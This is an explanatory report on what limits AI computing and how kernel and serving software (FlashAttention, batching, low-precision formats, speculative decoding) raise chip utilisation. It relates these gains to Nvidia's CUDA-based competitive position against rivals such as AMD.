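# AI compute bottlenecks, software optimisation and the competitive position of chip-design firms

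## What limits AI computing, and what does a chip-design firm sell?

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic these models need. The largest seller is Nvidia, a Californian company that started out making graphics chips for video games. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The amount of work an accelerator can do depends heavily on the software that runs on it, and programmers, lately joined by AI programs, keep finding ways to get more out of the same chip. These improvements matter to anyone short of computing power, and they matter to Nvidia because many people in the industry think its advantage over other chip designers lies largely in software.

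### Training and inference

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. To process a text, the computer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another. An ordinary processor (CPU) has dozens or at most a few hundred cores, each able to handle complex tasks. A graphics processor (GPU) has many thousands of simpler cores that work in parallel. A late 2023 column in Communications of the ACM explained that this design suits the huge number of matrix multiplications in a neural network. Nvidia and its rival AMD sell GPUs as accelerators. Google's TPU is an accelerator without graphics functions.

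Training sets the weights. The chips predict the next token in an enormous number of passages, measure the error, work backwards through the matrices to calculate how each weight should change, and update it. Thousands of accelerators share the job and have to exchange results at every step, so one slow link can delay all of them.

Inference, the use of a trained model, has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can multiply large matrices together and keep its arithmetic units busy. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the weights again from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor. The chip also keeps some intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, so that the model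 does not have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step. The cache saves a great deal of arithmetic but takes up more memory as the conversation gets longer.

Decode can leave a chip's arithmetic units idle most of the time. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, and runs on a chip that can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second and read 5 trillion bytes a second from memory. These are round numbers and describe no particular product. Reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, a multiplication and an addition per weight, takes 0.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle 99% of the time. If the software handles 32 users' requests together, one reading of the weights serves all of them and the arithmetic takes 6.4 milliseconds. The same chip then produces up to 32 times as many tokens in the same 20 milliseconds, though somewhat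 fewer in practice because it must also read 32 KV caches. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described inference as having overtaken training as the dominant workload, so this idle time is expensive.

### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

Most people who build models write their code in a framework and never write instructions for the chip itself. The most common framework is PyTorch, a toolkit for the programming language Python, in which one short line multiplies matrix x by matrix w. Several layers of software, together called the software stack, translate that line into instructions the chip can run.

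PyTorch first checks that the two matrices have compatible shapes and which device holds them. If the researcher has switched on a compiler, the compiler also examines the neighbouring lines of code and may merge the multiplication with an addition that follows, which avoids an extra memory access. PyTorch then usually passes the multiplication to a library of ready-made kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator. The library holds many kernels for matrix multiplication alone, because a method that is fast for two big square matrices can be slow for a long thin one. It selects a kernel based on the matrices' shape and number format. The driver, which links the operating system to the chip, passes the kernel on for execution. The kernel divides the matrices into tiles, copies each tile from HBM into a small and much faster memory on the processor, feeds it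 to the arithmetic units, adds up the partial results and writes the answer back. If a matrix is too large for one chip, communication software collects the pieces of the answer from several chips.

Nvidia and AMD each supply most of these layers for their own chips. Nvidia's programming platform is CUDA, and AMD's largely open-source counterpart is ROCm.

| Layer | On an Nvidia GPU | On an AMD GPU |
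|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Compiler | PyTorch's compiler with Triton, or Nvidia's own | PyTorch's compiler with Triton, or AMD's own |
| Library of matrix kernels | cuBLAS | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt |
| Communication | NCCL | RCCL |
| Driver | Nvidia's driver | AMD's driver |

The researcher's line of PyTorch can stay the same on both, but it may not run equally fast, because everything below the top row is different code or produces different code.

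A new chip needs all of this before anyone can use it. Lattner (2025), in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?*, contrasts this with ordinary processors, where a chip firm only had to connect its product to one shared compiler, LLVM, to be able to run Linux, web browsers and other existing software. AI has no such common layer. The firm has to support every combination of model type, number format, batch size and framework, and these combinations keep changing as research advances. Meanwhile, framework and library developers optimise for Nvidia's chips first. Lattner created LLVM and later worked on the software for Google's TPU, so he has first-hand experience of the problem. He also runs Modular, which sells an alternative to Nvidia's software, so he has a commercial interest in criticising the current situation.

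### Too few chips, or chips that wait

The amount of useful arithmetic that a company obtains is a product of three factors:

effective compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it could perform each second if its arithmetic units were never idle. Utilisation is the share of that rate which a workload achieves. Suppose a company owns 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second, and its training software reaches 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations takes 116 days. If the company's engineers raise utilisation to 50%, the run takes 93 days. To get the same speed-up with the old software, the company would need to buy 2,500 more chips.

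Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so if it starts at 40%, it can rise at most two and a half times. In decode it can start at a few per cent, which leaves much more room. Software can achieve further speedups by reducing the arithmetic that the answer requires, as the KV cache does, or by using shorter, less precise numbers, for which the chip has a higher peak rate. A reported speedup may combine all of these, and shorter numbers can make the model less accurate, so it helps to know where a given gain came from.

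The identity separates two causes of a compute shortage. The first is having too few chips. Adding more requires silicon wafers, the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, the memory itself, and electricity for the finished machine, and all four are needed. The second is having chips that run far below their peak, because they are waiting for memory, the network or each other, or because nobody has written a good kernel for the operation.

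The remedies differ most in speed. A better kernel can reach every installed chip of the same model as a software update, but expanding factory output takes longer. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes Nvidia's deals with six suppliers of packaging, testing, optical parts and substrates (the bases that chips sit on). The extra supply will arrive only from 2027 through 2028.

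In a large installation, the two shortages overlap. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, lists networking bandwidth, memory capacity, rack power, cooling and software deployment among the factors that increasingly determine how much work a cloud operator gets from its accelerators. Some of these limit how many chips the operator can switch on, and others limit how fully it can use them.

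### What a firm without factories contributes

Nvidia does not manufacture its chips. According to its annual report, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung make its wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply its memory; and contractors including Hon Hai and Wistron assemble, test and package its products. AMD works in much the same way. Such a firm's own contribution fits the identity quite well.

A chip's architects set its peak computing rate. They decide how many arithmetic units the chip has, which number formats those units handle, and how much memory supplies them with data and how fast.

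A chip-design firm's system designers and programmers work on utilisation. Nvidia's Blackwell rack joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with very fast links so they can act as one machine. Networking brought in more than $31 billion of the company's $194 billion in data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software. The company sells some of this software under paid licences but delivers much of the rest as part of the hardware, so hardware sales have to pay for most of those engineers.

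Nvidia's purchasing also affects how many chips it can supply. The company places non-cancellable orders, pays premiums and puts down deposits to secure parts and factory capacity in advance. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, these supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter. The new total is more than three times that quarter's revenue. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the total at $540 billion, including commitments to customers. If demand fell, Nvidia would still have to pay for its orders. As long as demand holds, a rival with an equally good design may be unable to get the factory capacity to make it.

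### When an advantage counts as a moat

A competitive moat is an advantage that rivals cannot cheaply copy, which lets a firm keep high margins even as they try. This is usually measured by gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.6% for the autumn quarter of 2024, 73.4% a year later and 74.8% in autumn 2026, by which time quarterly revenue had more than tripled from $35.1 billion. The margin for fiscal 2026 as a whole was lower, at 71.1% (NVIDIA, 2026), but about two points of the gap came from a single $4.5 billion charge on chips for China after the US government began to require export licences for them. The company forecasts 71–72% for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

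Nvidia passes so far, but when buyers want more chips than factories can make, any firm with chips to sell can charge high prices, whether or not it has a moat. The column in Communications of the ACM attributed Nvidia's high prices in 2023 partly to demand in excess of supply. A margin also doesn't show which part of the product rivals have failed to copy. Nvidia's management gives its own answer in the annual report, where it calls the confidence that CUDA gives customers "one of the deepest moats we have created".

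### Where CUDA came from and what it contains

In the early 2000s, a GPU could do little except draw three-dimensional scenes, using a procedure fixed in the hardware. Game developers wanted more realism, so chip makers began to let them run small programs on every pixel. Ian Buck, then a Stanford researcher, recalls on Nvidia's developer site that these programs had four or perhaps eight instructions and ran on a million pixels sixty times a second. Matrix multiplication also repeats one short calculation over a mass of data, and Buck's group saw that GPUs could do it. They developed Brook, a language that let C programmers write parallel programs for a GPU. Buck took the work to Nvidia in 2004, according to The Next Platform.

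Nvidia introduced CUDA in November 2006 for a single graphics card, the GeForce 8800. In the announcement, carried in Computer Graphics World's *Nvidia Introduces CUDA Architecture*, Nvidia promised solutions up to 100 times faster than "traditional approaches", which it did not specify. Buyers got a C compiler and standard libraries. A debugger and a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, were to follow, according to Computer Graphics World's *GPU Computing Uncovered*. Shortly before, the graphics firm ATI, which AMD had just bought, had presented a similar scheme called Stream Computing. Each scheme worked only on its maker's chips, which GraphicSpeak's *2007* called "the obvious catch".

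The survey *GPU Computing* reports that the GeForce 8800 GTX could handle more than 330 billion operations and 80 billion bytes of memory traffic a second, or about four operations for each byte. A current accelerator can perform hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so programmers now put much of their effort into moving data less often.

Neural networks became CUDA's main use only later. In 2012 AlexNet, a network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won a well-known image-recognition contest, and in 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of kernels for neural networks. Today CUDA consists of an extension of C and C++, a compiler for it, software that launches programs on the GPU, debuggers and profilers, and libraries for tasks such as linear algebra and communication between chips. By Nvidia's count, more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and the company's other tools.

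CUDA programs run directly only on Nvidia GPUs, and programming without CUDA requires somebody to recreate its drivers, libraries and tools. The column in Communications of the ACM compares this dependence to the old partnership of Intel processors and Microsoft Windows, because more chips in use attract more developers, whose programs increase demand for the chips. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*, companies have built millions of lines of code and many working routines on CUDA, and Amazon's internal documents once described CUDA as a major roadblock to the use of Amazon's own AI chips.

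### A puzzle about faster software

NVIDIA's annual report presents better software as purely beneficial. Improvements reach the chips that customers already own, lower their running costs and keep older chips valuable. Buyers should be willing to pay more for a chip that will get faster after delivery, but they could also delay their next order if the chips they own suddenly do twice the work.

Better software can help or hurt a chip-design firm, because it can speed up rivals' chips too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Nvidia chip reaches 40% utilisation and a rival's chip with the same peak rate reaches 25%. Nvidia's chip does 1.6 times as much work, and Nvidia can charge for the difference. If better programmers or AI agents then bring both chips to 50%, Nvidia's chip becomes a quarter faster and the rival's becomes twice as fast. Every customer is better off, but Nvidia has lost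 its reason for charging more. If Nvidia's engineers were the only ones who could write the new software, the same advance would widen the gap.

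## How much faster can better kernels make the same chip?

A kernel can run only as fast as the chip can calculate and memory can deliver data. The further today's kernels fall short of those two limits, the more programmers at Nvidia or a rival can still speed them up.

### The roofline

Suppose a kernel performs F operations and moves Q bytes between HBM and the processor. On a chip with a peak rate of P operations a second and a memory bandwidth of B bytes a second, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the transfer at least Q/B seconds. Even if the chip does both at the same time, the kernel needs at least the longer of the two. Dividing F by that time gives the highest speed the kernel can reach:

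attainable speed = min(P, B × F/Q)

The ratio F/Q, the number of operations per byte moved, is the kernel's arithmetic intensity. *Roofline*, a paper Williams, Waterman and Patterson first submitted in 2008, introduced the model for the multicore processors of the time. The model is named for the shape of the limit on a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, which slopes upward and then levels off. A kernel under the slope is memory-bound and would gain nothing from more arithmetic units, while one under the level part is compute-bound.

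Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, has a peak rate of 2,250 TFLOP/s (trillion operations a second) in BF16, a two-byte number format. Its memory delivers up to 8 terabytes a second. These figures come from *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and AMD. Dividing the peak rate by the memory bandwidth gives a threshold of about 281 operations per byte, compared with about four for the GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006. AMD's MI350X has a peak of 2,300 TFLOP/s and the same bandwidth, so its roofline is almost identical. If one chip runs the same job much faster than the other, the cause must be something the roofline leaves out, such as software, networking or the power limit.

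Decode for a single user falls far below the threshold. It performs two operations for each two-byte BF16 weight, or one operation per byte, which limits the speed to 8 TFLOP/s, about 0.4% of the B200's peak. No kernel can exceed that limit as long as the chip has to read every weight for every token. Processing several users' requests together increases the operations per byte, as NVIDIA tells developers, but that changes the workload and doesn't raise the limit for a single user.

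Utilisation alone is therefore a poor measure of a kernel's quality. A decode kernel at 0.3% of peak is close to perfect, while a large matrix multiplication at 330 TFLOP/s, an example from MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, leaves most of a B200 idle.

### Tiling, fusion and overlap

Programmers can change a kernel's arithmetic intensity without changing its result. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. If the chip reads each input once and writes the result once, it moves 6n² bytes in BF16, so the intensity is n/3. For n = 4,096, that is 1,365 operations per byte, far above the B200's threshold. A naive kernel, however, fetches a whole row and a whole column from memory for every number in the result. It moves 4n bytes for 2n operations, or half an operation per byte, and without caching it would run at 4 TFLOP/s.

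Tiling avoids most of those repeated fetches. If the kernel works on a square tile of the result, T numbers wide, it uses each number it copies into the processor's fast memory T times, which raises the intensity to T/2 operations per byte. A tile 256 numbers wide gives 128, still short of 281, and the fast memory has no room for much bigger tiles. Most of the remaining reuse comes from larger on-chip caches, which hold data fetched for one tile so that neighbouring tiles can use it too. Choosing the best tile is difficult because recommendation models, for example, contain thousands of differently shaped multiplications. Zhang and colleagues use a formula to predict the best tile in microseconds, and report 93% accuracy relative to exhaustive testing.

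Fusion removes memory traffic between operations. Suppose that after a multiplication a model adds a constant to each number, applies a simple function and rescales the result. Three separate kernels would each read and write every number, moving 12 bytes per number in BF16. One fused kernel reads and writes each number once, moving 4 bytes. The steps are memory-bound, so the fused version is about three times as fast. Compilers do much of this automatically. Fusion helps less in training, where the chip still has to save many intermediate values for the backward pass.

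Tiling and fusion reduce the number of bytes a kernel moves, and it can save more time by moving the rest while it computes. If a kernel fetches a tile, computes, and only then fetches the next, its total time is the sum of its compute time, F/P, and its transfer time, Q/B. If it fetches the next tile during the computation, the total falls towards the larger of the two. This makes the kernel at most twice as fast, and it can approach that limit only when the two times are equal. The first fetch and the last write cannot overlap with computation, so small matrices benefit less.

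### How FlashAttention works

Attention combines all of these techniques. It is the operation that lets a language model use information from other tokens when it processes a given token. The model first computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. Each list typically has 64 or 128 entries. For a text of N tokens, standard attention then proceeds as follows:

1. Multiply the queries by the keys, which gives an N × N table of scores, and write the table to HBM.
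2. Read the scores back, apply the softmax function to each row, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and write the weights to HBM.
3. Read the weights back, multiply them by the values and write the output.

The two tables are much larger than the inputs and the output. For 64 texts of 1,024 tokens and 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the operation), one table has about 1.07 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, it takes up 2.1 GB, 16 times as much as the queries. The chip writes and reads both tables, then discards them.

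Fusing the three steps is hard because of the softmax. The weight of a score s is eˢ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all scores in the row, so it seems that the kernel must see the whole row before it can compute a single weight. A running softmax solves this. For each row, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), a running sum of exponentials (ℓ) and a running weighted sum of values (o). When a new block of scores s and values v arrives, it updates them:

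m′ = max(m, largest new score)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + sum of e^(s − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) × o + sum of e^(s − m′) × v

After the last block, it divides o by ℓ. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the number format, and the factor e^(m − m′) corrects the older terms whenever the maximum rises.

For example, suppose a row has scores 1, 3 and 4 and values 10, 20 and 40, and the first block contains only the first two of each. After that block, the maximum score is m = 3, the sum of exponentials is ℓ = e⁻² + 1 = 1.135, and the weighted sum of values is o = 10e⁻² + 20 = 21.35. The next score raises the maximum to 4, so the kernel multiplies both sums by e⁻¹ and adds the new terms, which gives ℓ = 1.418 and o = 47.86. The output is 47.86/1.418, or about 33.8, the same as from an ordinary softmax over all three scores.

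In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) built a single kernel on this method. It loads blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast on-chip memory and writes only the output and a few numbers per row to HBM. The backward pass in training needs the attention weights again, so the kernel recomputes them block by block instead of storing them. In a test on the A100, an older Nvidia GPU, the kernel increased arithmetic by 13% but cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. The forward and backward passes together took 7.3 milliseconds, down from 41.7.

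The A100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, so the old traffic alone needed 20 to 27 milliseconds, while the new traffic needs only 2 or 3. Something other than HBM now limited the kernel's speed.

Attention in the language model GPT-2 ran up to 7.6 times as fast as in PyTorch's implementation, but the gain for a whole training run varied much more. GPT-2 trained three times as fast as with baseline implementations such as Hugging Face's. BERT-large, an older language model, trained only 15% faster, though on shorter texts and compared with a record-setting run from an industry benchmark. If attention takes up 20% of a run's time, speeding it up 7.6 times makes the whole run just 21% faster.

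### Each new chip needed a new version

Dao (2023) found in *FlashAttention-2* that the original kernel reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak, while good matrix multiplications reached 80–90%. Part of the problem was arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. The A100 performs 312 TFLOP/s in its matrix units but only 19.5 in its general-purpose units, so each operation outside a matrix multiplication takes as long as 16 inside one. The original kernel divided by ℓ after every block, and Dao postponed the division to the end of the row. He also spread single long texts over more of the chip's processors and reduced the data exchanged between groups of threads. The new version was about twice as fast and reached 50–73% of peak.

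*FlashAttention-3*, by Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, reports that the same kernel reached only 35% of peak on the next GPU, the H100. The H100 had new instructions for matrix multiplication, and the old ones can reach only two-thirds of its peak (Dao, 2026, lecture). The H100 is also slow at exponentials. With 128-entry lists, attention needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, but the chip performs exponentials at 1/256 of the rate, so they take half as long as the multiplications. Shah and colleagues overlapped the two by having two groups of threads alternate, so that one computes its softmax while the matrix units process the other's multiplications. In one test this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s. With other changes, it made the kernel 1.5 to 2 times as fast as its predecessor, with a maximum of 840 TFLOP/s, or 85% of peak. An earlier preprint, *FlashAttention-3*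 (2024), reported 740 TFLOP/s, or 75%.

Nvidia then replaced the instructions again in its Blackwell GPUs, and FlashAttention-3 did not work on them at all, as PyTorch's developers explain. Blackwell also doubled the rate of matrix multiplication in each processor block without speeding up exponentials. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the two now take equally long, at 2,048 clock cycles each for a typical tile. The paper's kernel computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation on the general-purpose units. It also corrects older terms only when the maximum has risen enough to matter. Skipping the other corrections does not change the final result, because the last division uses the same scale. In the backward pass, traffic to the fast on-chip memory was the tightest limit, and the kernel reduces that traffic by letting pairs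 of thread blocks share data. It reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak.

The newest improvement is in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026). For attention without a mask, its kernel replaces the running maximum with a constant, so older terms never need correcting, and computes all exponentials with a cruder approximation. On the same B200, the best speed rose from 1,582.5 to 1,786.8 TFLOP/s. The average gain across 24 test cases was 7.3%. Most language models that generate text use causal attention, in which each token may use only earlier ones. For causal attention, the average gain was 3.1%, and the forward pass became slightly slower. The approximations also reduced accuracy, raising the error in one of the gradients used in training from 0.24% to as much as 1.5%.

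| Kernel | GPU | Share of 16-bit peak | Speed against an earlier kernel on the same GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 25–40% | 2–4 times standard attention |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 50–73% | about 2 times FlashAttention |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | up to 85% | 1.5–2 times FlashAttention-2 |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | up to 71% | 1.1–1.3 times Nvidia's cuDNN 9.13 |
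| Fixed-shift version (2026) | B200 | up to 79% | 1.07 times FlashAttention-4 |

Gains have shrunk as existing kernels have improved. In a profile of the fixed-shift kernel without a mask, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all idle time would increase speed by only 3.7%. The measured speed is still about a fifth below the official peak. This suggests the chip ran below the clock speed assumed in that peak, though the profile and the speed measurement come from runs at different power limits.

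Much of the work on FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 went into regaining utilisation lost in the move to a new chip. According to *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025), open-source attention kernels first reached peak performance on the H100 two years after its release. A lead in kernels therefore fades unless someone keeps rewriting them, and Nvidia does so early. Its neural-network library, cuDNN, had fast attention for Blackwell before FlashAttention-4 appeared. FlashAttention-4, developed outside Nvidia, then beat cuDNN by up to 30%. Its developers also worked with Nvidia's engineers to bring some of their techniques into cuDNN, and newer versions are about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

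Hardware can also make a software trick less valuable. *FLAMIA* (2026), a paper on low-precision attention kernels, reports that the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, performs 32 exponentials per cycle in each processor block, compared with 16 on the B200. Exponentials once again take half as long as the multiplications, so a faster approximation saves less time.

### Utilisation in whole training runs

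Developers usually measure training efficiency as model FLOPs utilisation, which is the number of tokens processed per second times the number of operations the model needs per token, divided by the hardware's peak operations per second. Each token needs about six operations per weight used, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

Recent utilisation figures are well below those of the best attention kernels. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on B300 GPUs during steady running, or about 470 TFLOP/s per GPU, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Attention's core multiplications made up only about 2% of the arithmetic, so a faster attention kernel would have helped little unless attention took up a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

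In another run, 256 Nvidia GB200 GPUs trained a model with 8 billion parameters that generates images and video. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports 26% utilisation for this run, or 33% when the calculation includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory. Hardware counters showed 34%. Most of the seven-point rise came from the method of counting, and the chips did no additional useful work. Utilisation also depends on the peak throughput assumed for the chip. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses 2,500 TFLOP/s for the GB200, which would lower the Beam run's utilisation from 21% to 19%.

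Some models do far worse, such as a recommendation model in *EvoSkillRec* (2026) that trained at 1.43% of peak on six GPUs. The paper describes such low utilisation as common for models that do little dense arithmetic compared with their table look-ups. By contrast, Dao's FlashAttention-2 paper reported up to 72% of peak for a GPT-style model on A100s. That was a best case, and the A100's arithmetic units are easier to keep busy because its threshold is lower, at roughly 160 to 210 operations per byte.

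The "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays is a different measure from any of these figures. It can stay high in memory-bound work while model FLOPs utilisation falls, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains.

### The most that a better kernel can gain

Because utilisation cannot exceed 100%, a workload at utilisation u can run at most 1/u times as fast on the same chip, as long as the number format and the amount of arithmetic stay the same. The maximum speedup is 2.5 times for a workload at 40%, 4.8 times for the Beam run at 21% and 1.4 times for an attention kernel at 71%.

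Real headroom is usually smaller. Some chips cannot reach their advertised peak even on an ideal job. *LLMQ* (2025) measured 270 TFLOP/s for a very large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's L40S, three-quarters of the official 362. With that ceiling, a workload running at 40% of the official peak can speed up by at most a factor of 1.9. The official figure can also be too low. The 5060 Ti, a cheaper Nvidia card, reached 108% of its official peak. For memory-bound work, the roofline gives a much tighter limit than the formula 1/u. For a single-user decode kernel at 0.3% of a B200's peak, 1/u gives a possible speedup of more than 300, but memory bandwidth limits it to about 1.2. In a large training run, part of the missing utilisation is time spent waiting for the network or restarting after failures, which better kernels cannot recover.

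The bound also lets readers check reported speedups. If attention became 7.6 times as fast with the same useful arithmetic, the old version must have been running at no more than about 13% of peak, which is plausible for a program that kept writing huge tables to memory. A fivefold speedup over a kernel already at 40% of peak would be impossible unless the new kernel did a different calculation.

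Large speedups often come from a weak baseline. On the same GPU, FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7 times as fast as an attention kernel written in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python, and up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13. It has almost no lead over newer versions of cuDNN on that GPU. On AMD's MI355X, Hu and colleagues found that two existing kernels for one form of attention's backward pass ran at 30% and 24% of the best known speed. Replacing them with the best available kernel would give a speedup of three or four times without advancing the state of the art.

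Changing the calculation can also make a kernel faster. In causal attention, FlashAttention-2 skips the blocks of scores that belong to later tokens, which cuts the arithmetic by about half and makes it 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. Using numbers with fewer bits raises the chip's peak speed. The 4-bit kernels in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) run at up to 3,159 TFLOP/s on a B300, well above the chip's BF16 peak. Although the B300's 4-bit peak is 1.5 times that of the GB200, it was slightly slower on one long-text test, at 2,945 TFLOP/s against 2,998. With multiplication this fast, the softmax and the space in on-chip memory limited the kernel's speed.

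## How much do changes to the rest of the stack add?

A decode kernel can run close to its roofline and still leave most of a chip's computing capacity unused, because the roofline depends on how many tokens share each read of the weights. The inference engine, the program that accepts users' requests, groups them and runs the model, determines that number. The main open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. Nvidia has its own, TensorRT-LLM.

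### Keeping the batch full

Early engines ran requests in groups and started the next group only when the longest answer was complete. If four answers need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, the group runs for 1,000 steps and could produce 4,000 tokens, but it produces only 1,600. Continuous batching starts a new request as soon as an answer ends. If enough requests are waiting, throughput in this example rises by a factor of 2.5.

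Memory then limits the size of the batch. Early engines reserved one continuous block of HBM for each request's KV cache, big enough for the longest answer allowed, though most answers are shorter. In 2023 vLLM's developers found that actual data filled only 20–38% of the cache memory in existing systems. Their engine divides the memory into small pages, assigns them as the text grows and keeps a table of which pages belong to which request. It served two to four times as many requests as earlier systems at the same latency.

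A bigger batch raises throughput, the tokens per second that a GPU produces for all users, but lowers interactivity, the tokens per second that each user receives. Patel, Quilici and Shan calculate in *InferenceX v2* (2026) that DeepSeek R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that anyone can download, costs about $0.56 per million output tokens on B200s at 50 tokens a second per user and around $4 at 125. An inference speedup therefore means little without the speed per user at which it applies.

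At the fast end of the range, GPUs fall far short of the roofline. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) puts the bandwidth limit for one user of the model GLM-5 on eight B200s at about 3,000 tokens a second. No engine comes near that limit, because starting and synchronising thousands of separate kernels takes longer than reading the weights. The TileRT engine merges the whole decode phase into one kernel that stays on the chip. With short texts and 8-bit numbers, it reached 494 tokens a second. That is 3.6 times the best conventional result with 8-bit numbers and 1.9 times the best with 4-bit numbers. However, the eight GPUs then serve only one user at a time.

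### Fewer bits per number

Storing each weight in half as many bytes halves the traffic from HBM. If the chip has arithmetic units for the shorter format, its peak rate also doubles. The B200 peaks at 2,250 TFLOP/s in BF16, 4,500 in the one-byte format FP8 and 9,000 in the half-byte format FP4. For a fixed batch, each halving can at most double the speed. The freed memory can hold more KV caches, which may add to the gain by allowing a larger batch.

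Four bits can represent only 16 values, so engineers store a shared scale factor with each small block of numbers. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that Nvidia's version of FP4 has one scale for every 16 numbers, while an open standard that AMD uses has one for every 32. If each scale takes one byte, the two formats use 4.5 and 4.25 bits per number, so FP4 takes slightly more than half the space of FP8.

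Measurements suggest that switching from FP8 to FP4 less than doubles throughput. Patel and colleagues found that a GB300, the GPU in a newer Blackwell rack, had up to 65 times the throughput of an H100 when both used FP8, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used FP4. If both maxima occur at the same speed per user, FP4 contributed a factof about 1.5. It appeared to reduce accuracy very little, as FP8 scored only very slightly higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But current models solve those problems so easily that the test would miss subtler damage, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge.

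### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a prompt. The algorithm keeps a proposed token if the large model assigns it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's estimate divided by the draft model's. At the first rejection, it discards that token and all later ones, then draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution, so that the output follows exactly the same distribution as in ordinary decoding.

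If the large model accepts each proposal with probability a, and the draft contains k tokens, one pass produces on average

tokens per pass = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and k = 3, that is 2.95 tokens. The large model has to process four positions per user to get them, so the gain depends on how much arithmetic capacity is free. The chip from the earlier example needs 20 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic per token. The following figures ignore the time spent drafting and reading KV caches. With one user, a pass still takes 20 milliseconds, so decoding becomes 2.95 times as fast. With 32 users, the arithmetic takes 25.6 milliseconds and the speedup falls to 2.3 times. With 100 users, a pass takes 80 milliseconds, and speculation makes the service slower.

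DeepSeek's recent models have extra output layers that predict several tokens at once, so they need no separate draft model. This method, called multi-token prediction, cut the cost of running R1 in one FP4 test from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, according to Patel and colleagues. On a GB300 rack at 150 tokens a second per user, it cut the cost from $2.35 to $0.11, a factor of 21.

The factor of 21 comes from the required speed, since a draft of a few tokens cannot make each pass 21 times as productive. The example chip can read its weights only 50 times a second, so without speculation it cannot give even one user 100 tokens a second. With speculation it can give 32 users about 115 each. Near the highest speed a system can reach, a modest improvement lets it serve many users where it could previously serve few or none, so the ratio can become arbitrarily large.

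### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When the same GPUs process prompts and generate answers, every new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Engines can cut long prompts into chunks, which shortens each interruption but does not remove it. In disaggregated serving, one group of GPUs processes the prompt and sends the finished KV cache over the network to another group, which generates the answer.

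Operators can then choose the batch size and the number of machines separately for each phase. For prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, Patel and colleagues got the highest throughput with more prefill machines than decode machines, such as seven to two. When the system served a few users at high speed, one prefill machine could supply three or four decode machines.

Sending the cache over the network takes little time. Shan and colleagues estimate R1's cache for an 8,192-token prompt at about 290 megabytes, which a link of 50 gigabytes a second carries in 6 milliseconds, once per request. On AMD's MI355X, they report two to three times the throughput at the same interactivity for R1. But they note that AMD's disaggregated set-ups often did no better, or only slightly better, than a single machine, so the method helps only with good software for moving the data.

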